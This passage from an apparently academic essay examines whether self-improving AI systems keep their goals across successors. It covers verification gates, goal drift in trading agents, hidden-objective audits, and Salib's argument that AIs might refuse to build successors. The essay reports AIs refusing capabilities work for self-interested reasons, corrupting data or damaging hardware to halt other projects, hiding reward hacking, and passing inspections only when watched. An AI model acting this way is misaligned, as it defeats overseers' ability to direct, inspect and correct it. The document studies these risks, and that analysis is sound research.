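Sengupta built such tests into a coding agent that also has a frozen language model. The agent can edit its harness, which consists of the instructions, tools and step limits around the model. To judge an edit, the system runs the old and new harnesses on the same tasks. It calculates a cautious lower estimate of the gain, then subtracts an allowance for how the edit changes the data the agent will later see. The edit passes if the result is no lower than a small negative tolerance.

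That allowance addresses a problem that benchmark scores don't show. Most statistical guarantees assume that the tasks and the evaluator don't depend on the system under test, but an agent that improves itself helps produce both. Sengupta argues that the guarantees may still hold in this case, but nobody has shown that they do. He leaves open whether his combination of methods is safe under these conditions. The size of the allowance also depends on a number that the designer has to assume.

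The reported results provide almost no evidence about this test. It took about 90 minutes per round, compared with about 7 for the other scheduled components combined, so Sengupta switched it off in the main experiments. In the one run that included it, it accepted no edits. That run solved 36 of 52 SWE-bench tasks, while the control run solved 29 with what was in effect the same configuration. Sengupta attributes this difference of 7 to luck. The full system, without the test for harness edits, solved 34. He credits its methods with the gain of 5 over the control, but that gain is smaller than the difference he attributes to luck. The system also solved 4 more tasks than the control with a second model, but this result again comes from single runs.

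A smaller episode is a better argument for testing. About half of the edits the models proposed failed to apply, seemingly because the models had copied text with the plus and minus signs that mark changes in a bug report. After reading the code, a programmer would probably have added a line to strip the signs. The system tested this repair on 34 recorded failures and rejected it because it fixed none of them. The edits were aimed at code that an earlier patch had already replaced.

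### Modifications that carry proofs

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) brings proof back in a more limited role, dividing the work between a proposer and a gate. The proposer can be a person, a search program or a language model, and nobody has to trust it. It submits a modification together with a proof that the modification satisfies a stated policy. The gate is a small program that checks the proof. Language models make this more practical than it used to be, because they can write candidate proofs and the gate simply rejects any that are faulty.

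Amin's main example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose own rules are data that the running program can change. Every change must be a conservative extension, which means it may add behavior but must leave existing behavior as it was. One proposal gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) multiplies the three numbers and returns 24. Existing expressions such as (+ 1 2) still return the same results, so there is a proof that the change is a conservative extension, and the gate admits it. Another proposal would double every numerical result, so (+ 1 2) would return 6 instead of 3. No such proof exists for this change, and the gate rejects it before it takes effect.

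The paper reports no benchmark results, and an interpreter is very different from an agent that acts in the world. But the paper offers a kind of guarantee that the benchmark and the certificates do not. The guarantee covers all inputs, while a test covers only a sample. It also holds for the whole series of changes, because an extension of an extension still extends the original, so (+ 1 2) still returns 3 after a thousand admitted changes.

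The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise here because the gate checks every proof before the change takes effect, like a predecessor that checks its successor's proofs one at a time. This works as long as the checker stays in place. In Amin's design, a program can also change the policy at one level, but only through another gate one level up. The small program that checks proofs remains the trusted base. If an agent wanted to replace that program with one that accepts proofs in an equally strong theory, and to prove that the new one accepts only truths, it would again have to prove the statement that no consistent theory can prove about itself. Amin lists the theory of such repeated reflection as an open question.

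Whether a proof preserves a goal depends on the policy it checks. Suppose the policy requires a successor to be a conservative extension of the original program. If the original accepts exactly the register settings with sum 8 and product 12, the successor must accept them too and still reject 3 and 4. This policy doesn't restrict what the successor does with inputs that previously had no meaning, and it also preserves any errors in the original. For a language model, nobody knows how to write down the behavior that the proof should protect.

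### A thousand handovers

Suppose that at each handover a check leaves the predecessor 99.9 percent confident that the successor has the right goal, and that errors are independent. The confidence that all of a thousand successors had the right goal is then:

> 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

This is about 37 percent, even if no goal ever changed. The figure describes the evidence, and the evidence is the same whether or not one of the checks was wrong. Yudkowsky's hundred rewrites with a 1 percent risk each gave the same result, because both cases have one expected failure. To keep 95 percent confidence over the thousand handovers, the chance of error at each would have to be about 1 in 20,000:

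> 1 − 0.95^(1/1000) ≈ 0.00005

Independence is a strong assumption for checks that share a method. If they all overlook the same kind of fault, their errors will tend to occur together. For a thousand checks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, the overall confidence could then be as high as 99.9 percent. It could be zero if the errors never occur together. When each check has only a 1 in 20,000 chance of error, the relationship between errors no longer matters much, because the chance that any of the thousand checks is wrong is at most 5 percent.

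In the finite chain of theories, each successor can prove less than its predecessor. With statistical testing, successors can reason as well as their predecessors or better, but confidence in the whole line declines. More testing reduces this statistical loss, but it cannot restore a soundness schema that an agent has lost. Starting with a stronger theory, in turn, does not make a test that misses one fault in a thousand any more reliable.

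Still, a line of successors approved by statistical tests can also end. Suppose that the evidence from any one attempt is at most C times as likely as it would be if the candidate were no improvement. If αₖ is the part of the error budget δ allotted to attempt k, the chance of adopting a candidate at that attempt is at most C times αₖ, and the expected total number of adoptions is at most C times δ. With C = 1,000 and a budget of 5 percent, the limit is 50 expected adoptions. Wu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Their systems can avoid this limit by gathering stronger evidence over time, but starting a new budget when the old one runs out would give up the original guarantee.

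### Checking against the original

The 37 percent figure applies when each successor is compared only with its predecessor, because the thousandth then has the original goal only if every successor kept its predecessor's goal. If the developers instead compare the thousandth successor directly with a record of the original goal, and this check is as reliable as the earlier ones, they can be 99.9 percent confident in that successor regardless of what happened at earlier steps.

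A direct comparison with the original system also catches changes too small to notice one at a time. Wu and colleagues cite work from 2021 on medical prediction software, where a rule may approve an update that is slightly worse than the version in use. If each update may be a tenth of a point worse, a hundred approved updates can lower performance by ten points. Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. Sengupta's small negative tolerance could allow it, while Amin's policy prevents it by requiring every change to preserve the original's behavior.

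A check used on successive agents has to remain as reliable as it was for the first. A test that was hard for the first agent may be trivial for the thousandth, which may also recognize it as a test. A goal written in terms of atoms has to be translated before it can be compared with one written in terms of quantum fields, and the translation can drift even if the recorded goal stays the same. If the agents have rewritten the program that compares the goals, confidence in the result again depends on every agent in the line.

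Even if a check makes the developers confident that the present system is sound, they may still have only 37 percent confidence that no earlier version was faulty. This hardly matters for a program that solves coding tasks in an isolated environment, because the developers can delete a bad version. It is a serious problem if a faulty version could have done something irreversible while it ran, or hidden something from the next check.

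### Drift within a single run

The arithmetic requires an estimate of how often goals change, and there is little data on this for lines of successors. Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured a related quantity in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), which followed single agents through long runs with fixed weights. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio and was told either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it held. No stock served both goals, so the purchases showed which goal the agent was following. The drift score is the share of its budget that an agent put into stocks matching its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share in the test run. An agent that falls from 80 to 60 percent scores 0.2.

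In one setting, agents were told either to maximize profit or to minimize emissions, then received news stories and emails that favored the other goal but didn't order a change. When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximize profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 rounds of trading, and those told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The drift was much smaller when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one completely.

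Even these firmer instructions did not prevent drift in a second setting. The agent's goal was to reduce emissions, but it first had to pursue profit for 2 to 64 rounds as a means to that end, and then switch back. The longer agents had pursued profit, the worse they were at returning to the original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most reliable of the four models, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest version it failed to sell the ones it already held, with a drift score of 0.72 for inaction. It never misstated its goal when the researchers asked, so its answers would not have revealed the failure.

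Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the detour with filler text of the same length, the drift mostly disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. Drift returned when they filled the history with examples of meaningless replies, which suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern of their own earlier behavior. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant. They got clearer evidence by erasing the history at the end of the detour while keeping the portfolio and the instructions, after which longer detours no longer led to more drift.

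Erasing the history amounts to starting a fresh copy from the original goal, which Finnveden and colleagues suggested for difficult cases. It worked here because the change was in the run's record, not the weights. The models date from 2024, and twenty runs per setting in one artificial market can't show how often other systems would behave this way. It is also unclear whether the goal changed at all, because an agent that keeps the wrong stocks while correctly stating its goal may have the same goal and be worse at pursuing it.

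### What inspection can find

Successors trained on their predecessors' output can inherit traits that aren't visible in that output. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The second model also developed the preference for owls, although the lists never mentioned any animal. The same happened with harmful tendencies, and with code instead of numbers. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting weights.

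A predecessor that checks its successor's training data for signs of a changed goal could therefore find none and still pass on a changed goal. The same process could in principle help preserve a good goal, but the experiments give no reason to expect it to transmit only the traits a developer wants. Generating the data with an unrelated model would probably prevent this transfer, but would also make the successor less like its predecessor in other ways.

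An alternative is to examine the finished model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders used in its training, and to avoid admitting this. Four teams that did not know the objective tried to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

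The theory has always assumed the access that made the difference, since it has a predecessor read its successor's code. But reading weights doesn't establish anything about every action the successor could take, as line (3) of the derivation does. The teams found an objective that someone had planted, and they knew there was something to look for. An audit that finds nothing in a model nobody tampered with is harder to interpret, because the auditors may lack the method that would reveal a hidden objective. To calculate the risk over a thousand handovers, one would need to know how often such audits miss a real change of goal, and three successes out of three are too few to distinguish an error rate of 1 in 20,000 from one of 1 in 5.

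## Whether to build a successor that cannot be verified

When proofs, tests and audits leave some doubt about a successor's goal, the predecessor still has to decide whether to build it. The usual expectation is that AIs able to improve themselves "probably will", because being smarter helps with almost any goal (see, for instance, If Anyone Builds It, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*). In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) argued that most such AIs would have good reason not to improve themselves. People have the same reason to be wary of building an AI more capable than they are.

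### Salib's argument

Salib takes three premises from the standard case for AI risk: a highly capable system can have almost any goal, it has a use for resources and for staying in operation whatever that goal is, and its maker will find it hard to ensure that it has the intended goal. None of these premises depends on the maker being human. An AI that builds a more capable successor may therefore end up with a stronger competitor, and if it judges that outcome by its present goal, it has a reason not to build the successor.

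A program can copy its goal into its successor, but Salib gives two reasons why this may not work. One is that the goal may refer to the agent itself. If an AI's goal is to make as many paper clips as it can, and it gives a successor the same goal, each counts only its own paper clips and the two compete for metal. Salib expects many AIs to have goals like this, since training usually has to reward a system for what the system itself does.

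The other reason is that an AI's goal may differ from the one its training rewarded. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests in a world with more chests than keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. An AI trained to make paper clips might likewise come to value bending metal. If it trains a successor with the same reward, the successor may discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but its maker wanted bent metal. To pass on its actual goal, the maker would have to find that goal among its billions of parameters, which is as hard for an AI as for people. The register agent doesn't have this problem, because its goal is a line of text.

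The argument also covers self-modification. An AI that retrains itself on new data doesn't create a second agent, but the resulting system may still have a different goal. Salib concludes that if the new system would not share the AI's goal, the AI should neither create it nor become it. He sets aside whether the new system would be the same individual as the original AI.

Keeping a backup of the old version doesn't solve the problem. On the AI Alignment Forum, petersalib argued that the changed agent would not want to go back, because it would protect its new goal. Someone else would have to hold the backup and be able to restore it. The agent could also try to stop just before its goal changed, but it would have to understand its own parameters well enough to see the change coming.

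Salib considered two kinds of self-improvement that seem safer. An AI could run many exact copies of itself, but copies with self-referential goals are rivals, and large groups can behave in ways that no member intends. It could also move to faster hardware, which Salib thought relatively low in risk, though a mind that runs much faster may develop different priorities. To get that hardware, the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people would be more likely to notice.

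Gans had reached a similar conclusion earlier, using an economic model. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), he showed that an AI built to make paper clips may refrain from developing more powerful AI because it would face the same control problem as its human makers. Salib noted that this model depends on two disputed assumptions: that an AI can improve itself only by building narrower systems that specialize in gaining power, and that it cannot solve alignment, the problem of giving a system the intended goal. His own argument doesn't need the first assumption and treats the second as a question of timing.

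### Which ability comes first

An AI is in the position Salib describes only if it can improve itself, recognizes the risk, and cannot yet align the result. He therefore asked in what order an AI is likely to gain these three abilities. To recognize the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it needs both this understanding and advanced research skills. Alignment is probably harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than one that is both capable and aligned.

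On this ordering, progress would level off at roughly human ability while the AIs worked on alignment, at least if the decision were theirs. People would then have a chance to solve alignment first. If alignment turned out to be the easier problem, the AIs would not need to pause, but people would probably solve it soon too. In a Lawfare podcast, Salib said only that the danger from self-improvement is "somewhat lower" than in the standard story if AIs recognize the risk first.

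AI systems that carry out research on request don't fit Salib's argument well. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) reports acting as an ordinary user and asking an AI to train a language model from scratch and then improve it. The AI did both without objection. This is weak evidence against the argument, because the new model was far less capable than its maker and no threat to it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a better counterexample, because its agents improved their own program without having to consider whether the next agent would share a goal.

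Salib's definition of self-improvement excludes such tools, though he calls them a serious danger. His conclusion therefore covers only AIs that act on goals of their own, and a company may be able to automate much of its research without such an AI.

### A threshold for building

Salib gives a reason to refuse, but whether it is decisive depends on what the maker stands to gain or lose. Suppose a successor that shares the maker's goal is worth 100 to the maker, having no successor is worth 80, and a successor with another goal is worth 0. If p is the maker's confidence that the successor shares its goal, building is better when:

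> 100p + 0(1 − p) > 80, that is, when p > 0.8

More generally, let S be the value of a successor that shares the goal, N the value of no successor, and D the value of a successor with a different goal. If S is greater than N and N is greater than D, the maker should build when:

> p > (N − D) / (S − D)

| Situation | S | N | D | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80% |
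| The maker expects to be shut down soon | 100 | 5 | 0 | 5% |
| A rival will probably take over unless the maker builds | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| A rival does the same damage either way | 25 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| A successor with another goal would still be fairly useful | 100 | 80 | 60 | 50% |
| A successor with another goal would do active harm | 100 | 80 | −100 | 90% |
| The improvement is small | 82 | 80 | 0 | 98% |

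The maker's decision depends on how confident it is that the successor shares its goal, not on whether the successor actually does, so it can err even if it has weighed its evidence perfectly. With the original values, building at 70 percent confidence is worth 70, less than the 80 from not building, so the maker refuses. If its confidence is accurate, seven of every ten successors it refuses to build at this level would have shared its goal, and it loses 20 each time it refuses one of those. At 90 percent confidence it builds, but one in ten of these successors has a different goal, and it loses 80 each time it builds one of those.

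### Rivals and poor prospects

Competition lowers the confidence a maker needs before building a successor it cannot verify only if refusing to build would leave the maker more exposed to rivals than building would. If a rival would reduce the value of every outcome by three quarters, whether or not the maker builds, a maker that needed 80 percent confidence without the rival still needs 80 percent.

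Conitzer examined competition as a game between two parties, such as companies or countries, that each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems over and over. A party that starts gains 1, and its project does an expected damage of r to both parties. If both start and the risks add up, both suffer 2r. But the risks may also overlap completely. Perhaps such projects always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which. A second project then adds no danger. With r = 3/2, one party's payoffs are:

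| Rival's choice | Start | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Rival refrains | −1/2 | 0 |
| Rival starts, and the risks add up | −2 | −3/2 |
| Rival starts, and the risks overlap completely | −1/2 | −3/2 |

If the two projects' risks add up, refraining is better whatever the rival does. If the risks overlap completely, starting is better when the rival starts and refraining is better when it doesn't, even though r is the same. If they overlap partly, starting is better against an active rival whenever a second project would add less than 1 to the damage.

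Conitzer compares this to two neighbors who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other loses nothing by doing the same. Both would be better off if neither did, and Conitzer thinks they should be able to agree on this. With r = 3/4 and risks that add up, an agreement is harder to keep, because each party gains by starting whether or not the other does, even though both end up at −1/2 if both do.

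Salib expected AIs to manage such agreements better than people, because there might be only a few capable AIs at first, exact copies could infer each other's plans, and other AIs could show each other their code. He acknowledged that understanding the code might be a hard problem. An AI that solved it could probably read its successor's goal too, and would then have less reason to refuse to build the successor.

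A maker with poor prospects may build even without a rival. Manheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, points out that today's models help create their replacements rather than improve themselves, and that the company then discards them. He sees this as a reason for AIs to refuse, particularly since the company will try to give each new model the goals the company wants, not the previous model's goals. But a model that expects deletion either way gives up little by building, and one reader suggested in the discussion of Manheim's piece that badly treated AIs might prefer to gamble. In the table, a maker that expects to be shut down soon needs only 5 percent confidence if its goal depends on its own survival. If other agents will pursue the same goal after its deletion, N may still be high.

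### Makers that build anyway

A single maker can build a successor even if all the others refuse. If each of a hundred makers independently has a 5 percent chance of building one, the chance that at least one maker does is about 99.4 percent. That maker may not care whether the successor shares its goal, or it may overestimate the chance that the successor will.

The makers that build will tend to be the overconfident ones. Suppose every maker has a 70 percent chance of building a successor that shares its goal, but should build only if that chance is above 80 percent. If the makers' estimates scatter around 70 percent, those with estimates above 80 percent will build, and all of them will be wrong to do so. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* similarly expected that the first AIs to attempt a takeover would be those that most overrated their chances.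 Another argued that companies favor AIs that do productive research, which puts pressure on those AIs to believe their alignment methods work.

Manheim concedes that a company whose model refuses can try again until it gets one that complies. When a reader asked whether training could simply remove such refusals, the reply was that this might not be easy, because a model may recognize the training environment and behave differently elsewhere. Nobody in the discussion cited a real case of such a refusal, though one participant described a tabletop exercise in which people playing misaligned AIs refused to build superintelligences that they didn't expect to control.

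Salib's answer relies on the first capable AIs being few and willing to interfere with others. They might corrupt research data or damage hardware to stop people from building more capable systems. If they don't interfere, he expects people to keep making new AIs, and the agreement among the existing ones could break down. His argument therefore supports a delay more strongly than a lasting halt.

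The makers that refuse may also be the ones whose successors people would prefer. An AI with a short, precise goal can probably check a successor more easily than one whose goal is as complicated as human welfare. A rule that requires confidence in the successor would then hold back the AI with the complicated goal more.

### Smaller changes

A maker may find a slightly better version of itself easier to check than an entirely new system. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AIs about as capable as people could begin by building a slightly more capable successor that they can still trust. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that the alignment researcher Jan Leike considers it "much easier" to build a trustworthy model that matches people at alignment research than to align one much smarter than they are.

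As petersalib, Salib agreed that some changes carry less risk, but thought them less likely to transform an AI's capabilities. The threshold shows another difficulty. Suppose ten small steps raise the maker's value from 80 to 100, two points at a time, and a change of goal at any step reduces it to 0. The first step needs a confidence of 80/82, the second 82/84, and so on up to 98/100. Multiplied together, these give:

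> (80/82) × (82/84) × … × (98/100) = 80/100

Taking all ten steps requires the same 80 percent combined confidence as taking one large step. Smaller changes help only if they are so much easier to check that the combined confidence rises, or if a failure does less damage. For example, if a failed first step left the maker with 75 instead of 0, the maker would need only about 71 percent confidence to take that step. But the successor would judge the next step by its own slightly different goal.

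A small change can also affect the checks, and may then matter more than a large change elsewhere. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that if an AI revises the process that selects its successors, earlier guarantees for that process have to be checked again.

Another commenter on Manheim's post rejected Salib's comparison with human makers because an AI has its own program and the process that created it, and can experiment with both. The best available training methods have also already produced this AI, so they may produce others like it. This is an advantage over a person trying to build a trustworthy AI, but whether it is enough depends on how far an AI can improve before it needs methods that are new to it as well.

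### Better inspection

Better tools for reading a model's goals could supply the missing confidence, and the improvement needed may be modest. Suppose the maker is 70 percent confident, and an inspection passes every successor that shares its goal but misses a changed goal 10 percent of the time. After a pass, its confidence is:

> 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.96

This is well above 80 percent. Any inspection that misses fewer than about 58 percent of changed goals would be good enough. A maker that starts at 10 percent confidence needs an inspection that misses fewer than about 2.8 percent.

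A perfect inspection would raise the more confident maker's expected value from 80 to 94, because the maker would build in the 70 percent of cases where the goals match and refuse in the rest. The maker should therefore be willing to give up as much as 14 in expected value for such an inspection, and waiting for better tools may be preferable to building now or refusing permanently.

These calculations fail if a successor with changed goals can pass the inspection on purpose. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a safe-looking evaluation cannot certify a self-improving system, since a model may behave well only while it believes someone is watching. If successors with changed goals pass as often as the others, a pass leaves the maker's confidence at 70 percent. An inspection that reads the goal from the model's parameters would be harder to fool than one that observes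 behavior.

Salib sees interpretability as one of the main obstacles to alignment, for AIs and people alike. If an AI solves interpretability before people do, it can build successors that share its goal. That removes its reason to refuse to build them, but doesn't make them safer for people if the AI's goal was harmful.

Conitzer doubts that AIs could do all of this work for us. He argues that building an AI to take over alignment research completely would be the last alignment work people do, and that they would have to get it right without clearly understanding what could go wrong.

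### Refusing without a proof

The proof-based agent has no probability threshold for building a successor. It refuses to build an exact copy of itself that it considers 99.9 percent likely to do well, and it would also refuse to build an unfamiliar agent with a 10 percent chance, because it has no proof for either. It also decides without considering how good or bad it would be to have no successor.

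| Successor | Proof-based agent | Agent with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, 99.9% confidence, no proof | Refuses | Builds, because 99.9 is more than 80 |
| New design, 70% confidence | Refuses | Refuses, because 70 is less than 80 |
| New design, 70% confidence, but having no successor is worth only 20 | Refuses | Builds, because 70 is more than 20 |
| Replacement that provably never acts | Licenses | Refuses if the maker could achieve more itself |

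The proof-based agent loses value whenever it cannot verify a good successor, as with the exact copy. It also assumes that the null outcome is harmless, so its criterion accepts that outcome even if a rival will take over while the agent does nothing. The agent's proofs are also only as reliable as its axioms, as the example of the agent that writes 3 and 6 shows.

The agent with a threshold takes risks that the proof-based agent would avoid. Suppose a thousand makers are each correctly 90 percent confident in their successors. If they all build, the expected total value is 90,000, compared with 80,000 if they all refuse, but about a hundred of the successors will have other goals. The 90,000 figure is right only if one maker's failure doesn't harm the others. If all thousand share one world, a single failure might destroy what everyone else has gained.

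Overconfidence makes building an unverifiable successor riskier. A maker that reports 85 percent confidence but is right only 70 percent of the time will build successors expecting better results than it gets on average. It could correct this by comparing past estimates with results, but it has no such record for the first successor of a new kind. Even if its estimates are accurate, the risk compounds as it builds more successors.

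If failure is bad enough, the two policies become more alike. With D at minus one million and the other values unchanged, the threshold is about 99.998 percent. The agent then refuses almost every successor it can't verify, including the exact copy, because 99.9 percent confidence is no longer enough. But if having no successor is nearly as bad as failure, the threshold drops again, while the proof-based agent still refuses.

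The threshold is also only as good as the values the maker puts into it. At an event in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. Suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to making sure AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thought the participants had imagined very different outcomes. Some pictured a more powerful version of present AI, while others pictured AI that acts independently in the physical world or thinks in ways people cannot follow. D could differ greatly between these outcomes, so people who agreed on the probability of a shared goal might still disagree about whether to build.
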